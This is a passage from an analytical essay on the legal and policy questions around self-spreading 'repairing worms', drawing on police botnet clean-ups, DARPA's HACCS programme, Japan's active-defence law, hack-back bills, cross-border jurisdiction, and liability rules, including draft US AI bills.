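### Why these are not precedents for a worm

Police usually knew which machines they were going to change, or waited for infected machines to contact a server the police controlled. Either way, the infection had already determined which computers would be targets. A worm that looks for a flaw has to find its own targets, which include machines that nobody has attacked.

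The changes were also narrow enough to test. The FBI tested the PlugX command beforehand and found that it did not affect the computers' normal functions. For Operation Masquerade, the government tested its commands on the affected router models, with help from MIT Lincoln Laboratory. A few commands for a few known models are much easier to check than a repair for every machine with a particular flaw. But the claims that nothing broke come mainly from the agencies that did the work, and nobody has published an independent survey of the owners.

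Most of the operations left the original vulnerability open. In 2022, when the FBI removed the Cyclops Blink malware from the devices that controlled a Russian botnet, the Justice Department told victims that they still had to fix the vulnerability themselves. Authorities have been more willing to delete an intruder's program than to patch the owner's software, although patching is the main purpose of a repairing worm.

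A judge who approves a clean-up can ask which machines it will affect, how long it will last and what the command does. A worm's author could answer only the last question with much confidence. American warrants must describe in some detail what officers may search, but a worm would find most of its targets after the judge had signed the warrant. If something went wrong, police could also stop a clean-up run from a server by switching the server off, whereas a self-copying program would keep running.

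The cases partly support the argument for acting without consent. Courts have accepted that protecting the public can justify a small, reversible change to a hijacked machine, even if its owner learns of it only afterwards. They have not had to decide whether protecting the public could also justify releasing a program that spreads. Police have cleaned hundreds of thousands of machines without such a program, so a judge might reasonably ask why one was necessary.

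### DARPA's autonomous agents

The American government has nevertheless paid for research into something much closer to a repairing worm. In 2017 DARPA announced Harnessing Autonomy for Countering Cyberadversary Systems (HACCS), a programme to develop software agents that could enter networks containing botnet-infected devices and neutralise the infection without the owners' help. DARPA argued that responding to each infection by hand was too slow, and that existing ways of acting on other people's machines were too imprecise to be safe.

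HACCS divided the problem into three parts. One group of researchers would identify infected networks and the kinds of devices on them. Another would develop reliable ways to enter them through publicly known flaws without disrupting the network. A third would build the agents, which would move through the network, find the hostile programs and stop them.

The safety requirements covered each of these steps. Researchers had to measure how accurately they identified networks and devices, and how stable each method of access was. The agents had to cause as few side effects as possible, and DARPA wanted strong assurance that they would behave correctly. These goals closely match the premises about safe repair and control. They also show that in 2017 DARPA did not think existing methods were good enough.

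DARPA has said little about how well the complete HACCS system worked. Researchers funded by the programme have published tools for analysing malware and infected machines, but there seems to be no public account of an agent cleaning a real network owned by a stranger. The programme therefore suggests that the idea deserved study, but not that anyone has made it safe. It also did not settle who would be entitled to release such agents. An agent that moved from an infected camera to an uninfected server would need permission for the server as well, which a warrant limited to hijacked machines might not provide.

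### Japan's law and proposals for private action

Japan has gone further than most democracies in writing such powers into law. In May 2025 its parliament passed a law allowing the police to enter and disable computers involved in serious cyberattacks. In the most serious cases, the armed forces can do so on the prime minister's orders. An independent commission must normally approve each operation, but in an emergency officers can act first and report afterwards. The government planned to bring these powers into force in October 2026, and the rest of the system by the end of 2027.

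The law is about stopping attacks, so a hijacked camera could qualify, even if its owner is innocent, but a camera that is only vulnerable would not. Japan has a gentler scheme for vulnerable devices. Since 2019, a government research institute has been allowed to try common passwords on devices connected to the internet. If one works, the institute tells the internet provider, which warns the owner. This doesn't repair the device at once, but a wrong guess about what the device does causes little harm.

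In the United States, the Active Cyber Defense Certainty Act, which Representative Tom Graves introduced in 2017 and 2019, would have given hacked companies a defence to criminal charges if they entered an attacker's computer to identify the attacker, disrupt the attack or destroy their own stolen files. They would have had to tell the FBI first. The defence would not have covered destroying other people's data or recklessly injuring someone, and owners of damaged computers could still have sued. Congress did not pass either version.

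The bill would have done little to help the author of a repairing worm. It protected only companies that had been attacked, and only for acts against the computers involved in the attack, whereas a repairing worm enters the machines of people who have done nothing to its author. Opponents of the bill still worried about innocent owners, because attackers usually work through hijacked machines, so a company that struck back might well disable a hospital's server.

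A newer proposal revives the letter of marque, by which governments once licensed private ships to attack their enemies. Representative David Schweikert's 2025 bill would let the president license private operators to act against foreign cybercriminals. It too targets criminals, not unpatched machines, and it had not become law when the government adopted a more cautious version of the idea. American officials described the Sality operation as an example of the first part of President Trump's cyber strategy, in which companies help to disrupt criminal networks. In that operation, the company worked with police, who could coordinate with foreign governments and arrange for someone to warn the machines' owners.

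### Machines in other countries

A warrant from an American judge does not give the FBI authority over a computer in Peru. The PlugX warrants covered only machines in the United States, and Operation Masquerade dealt only with the American part of the Russian network. France took a different view of Retadup because its police changed only a server in France, even though this deleted the program from computers across Latin America. Few governments would object to the removal of a cryptocurrency worm, but they might object if the same method had crashed a hospital's computers.

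In the international operation to remove PlugX, the French company Sekoia controlled the malware's command address. It was worried about the legal consequences of sending a deletion order around the world and left the decision to national authorities, SecurityWeek reported. Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Campaign Targets PlugX Malware with Innovative Portal* reports that 34 countries asked for data on their infected networks, 22 expressed interest in cleaning them and ten went ahead. Each could log in to Sekoia's website and choose which networks to clean. The company then sent 59,475 deletion orders to 5,539 internet addresses, an average of about 11 each. Several infected machines may have shared an address, or USB drives may have kept reinfecting machines after they were cleaned.

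This seems a fair way to respect borders, though it left many infected machines alone. It also depended on one server checking, each time a machine made contact, whether the government of that machine's country had agreed. A worm would have to check this itself. It could look up the country in which an internet address is registered, but such records are sometimes wrong. If it copied itself over a company's private network from an office in Lyon to one in Lima, it might not detect that it had left France.

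A repair worm's author could face charges in both Britain and the United States if it spreads between them. Britain's Computer Misuse Act applies if either the author or the affected computer is in the part of the United Kingdom bringing the case, and the American Computer Fraud and Abuse Act can cover foreign computers that affect American commerce. The Budapest Convention lets police in one member country read data stored in another if someone with the right to disclose it consents, but that provision does not authorise anyone to repair a machine.

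### Who pays when a repair breaks something

If a private worm broke the dentist's server, its author would be liable in principle. American law lets victims sue over unauthorised access, but an owner generally needs at least $5,000 in losses, or some other serious harm such as a possible effect on medical care. A camera owner who lost $60 could not sue under this law alone. Prosecutors can add up losses from a series of intrusions to reach the threshold, but the statute does not give private owners that right. Most people who wrote repairing worms have been anonymous, and few could pay for 10,000 broken machines.

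Governments can compensate people whose computers are damaged by a clean-up, but may not have to. An American whose computer the FBI had broken could claim for negligence under the Federal Tort Claims Act, but that law excludes claims over decisions that involve official judgement, which might well include the decision to run the clean-up. None of the Justice Department's announcements describes a compensation fund. A state that wants to change people's machines for the public good could reasonably be expected to set one up, since the owners take a risk that benefits everyone.

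Even an update from a company's own supplier can lead to a lawsuit. Delta Air Lines sued CrowdStrike over the faulty file of July 2024, claiming losses of about $500 million. In 2025 a judge in Georgia allowed most of the case to continue, including a claim of computer trespass. Delta said it had turned off automatic updates, so it had not agreed to this one. If a paid supplier may have trespassed by sending a file to its own customer, a stranger who releases a repair worm has a poor chance of persuading a court that the computers' owners would have welcomed it.

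Lawmakers are also reconsidering software makers' liability. *UK to look at making software companies liable for cyber breaches* (Martin, 2026) reports that the British government will consult in 2027 on "where liability for cyber breaches should sit". New European Union rules, which apply to products sold after 9 December 2026, make manufacturers liable for harm from defective software, including AI, without proof of negligence. Only individuals can receive compensation, and not for the loss of data used for work, so the dentist's missing appointments would not be covered. The rules also exempt free, open-source software supplied outside any business, which might include a volunteer's worm. More liability for the makers of vulnerable devices could reduce the need for a worm, because a maker who has to pay for break-ins has a reason to supply patches.

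AI agents complicate the legal question because the person who released one may not have chosen what it did. Three proposals to regulate the most advanced AI were before the US Congress in early December 2026, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet*, but none is law. One of them, a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties.

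The draft bill would fit an agent that a company had told to repair its own computers, but that also altered a supplier's. It fits less well if somebody told an agent to enter strangers' machines. The user would have intended the break-ins but the model's developer would not, so the bill's final wording would have to make clear whose intentions count. The developer of an open-weight model might not know that anyone had used it this way. The person who released the agent could still face charges under ordinary computer crime laws, which require that the person meant to gain access, but not that they foresaw each repair.
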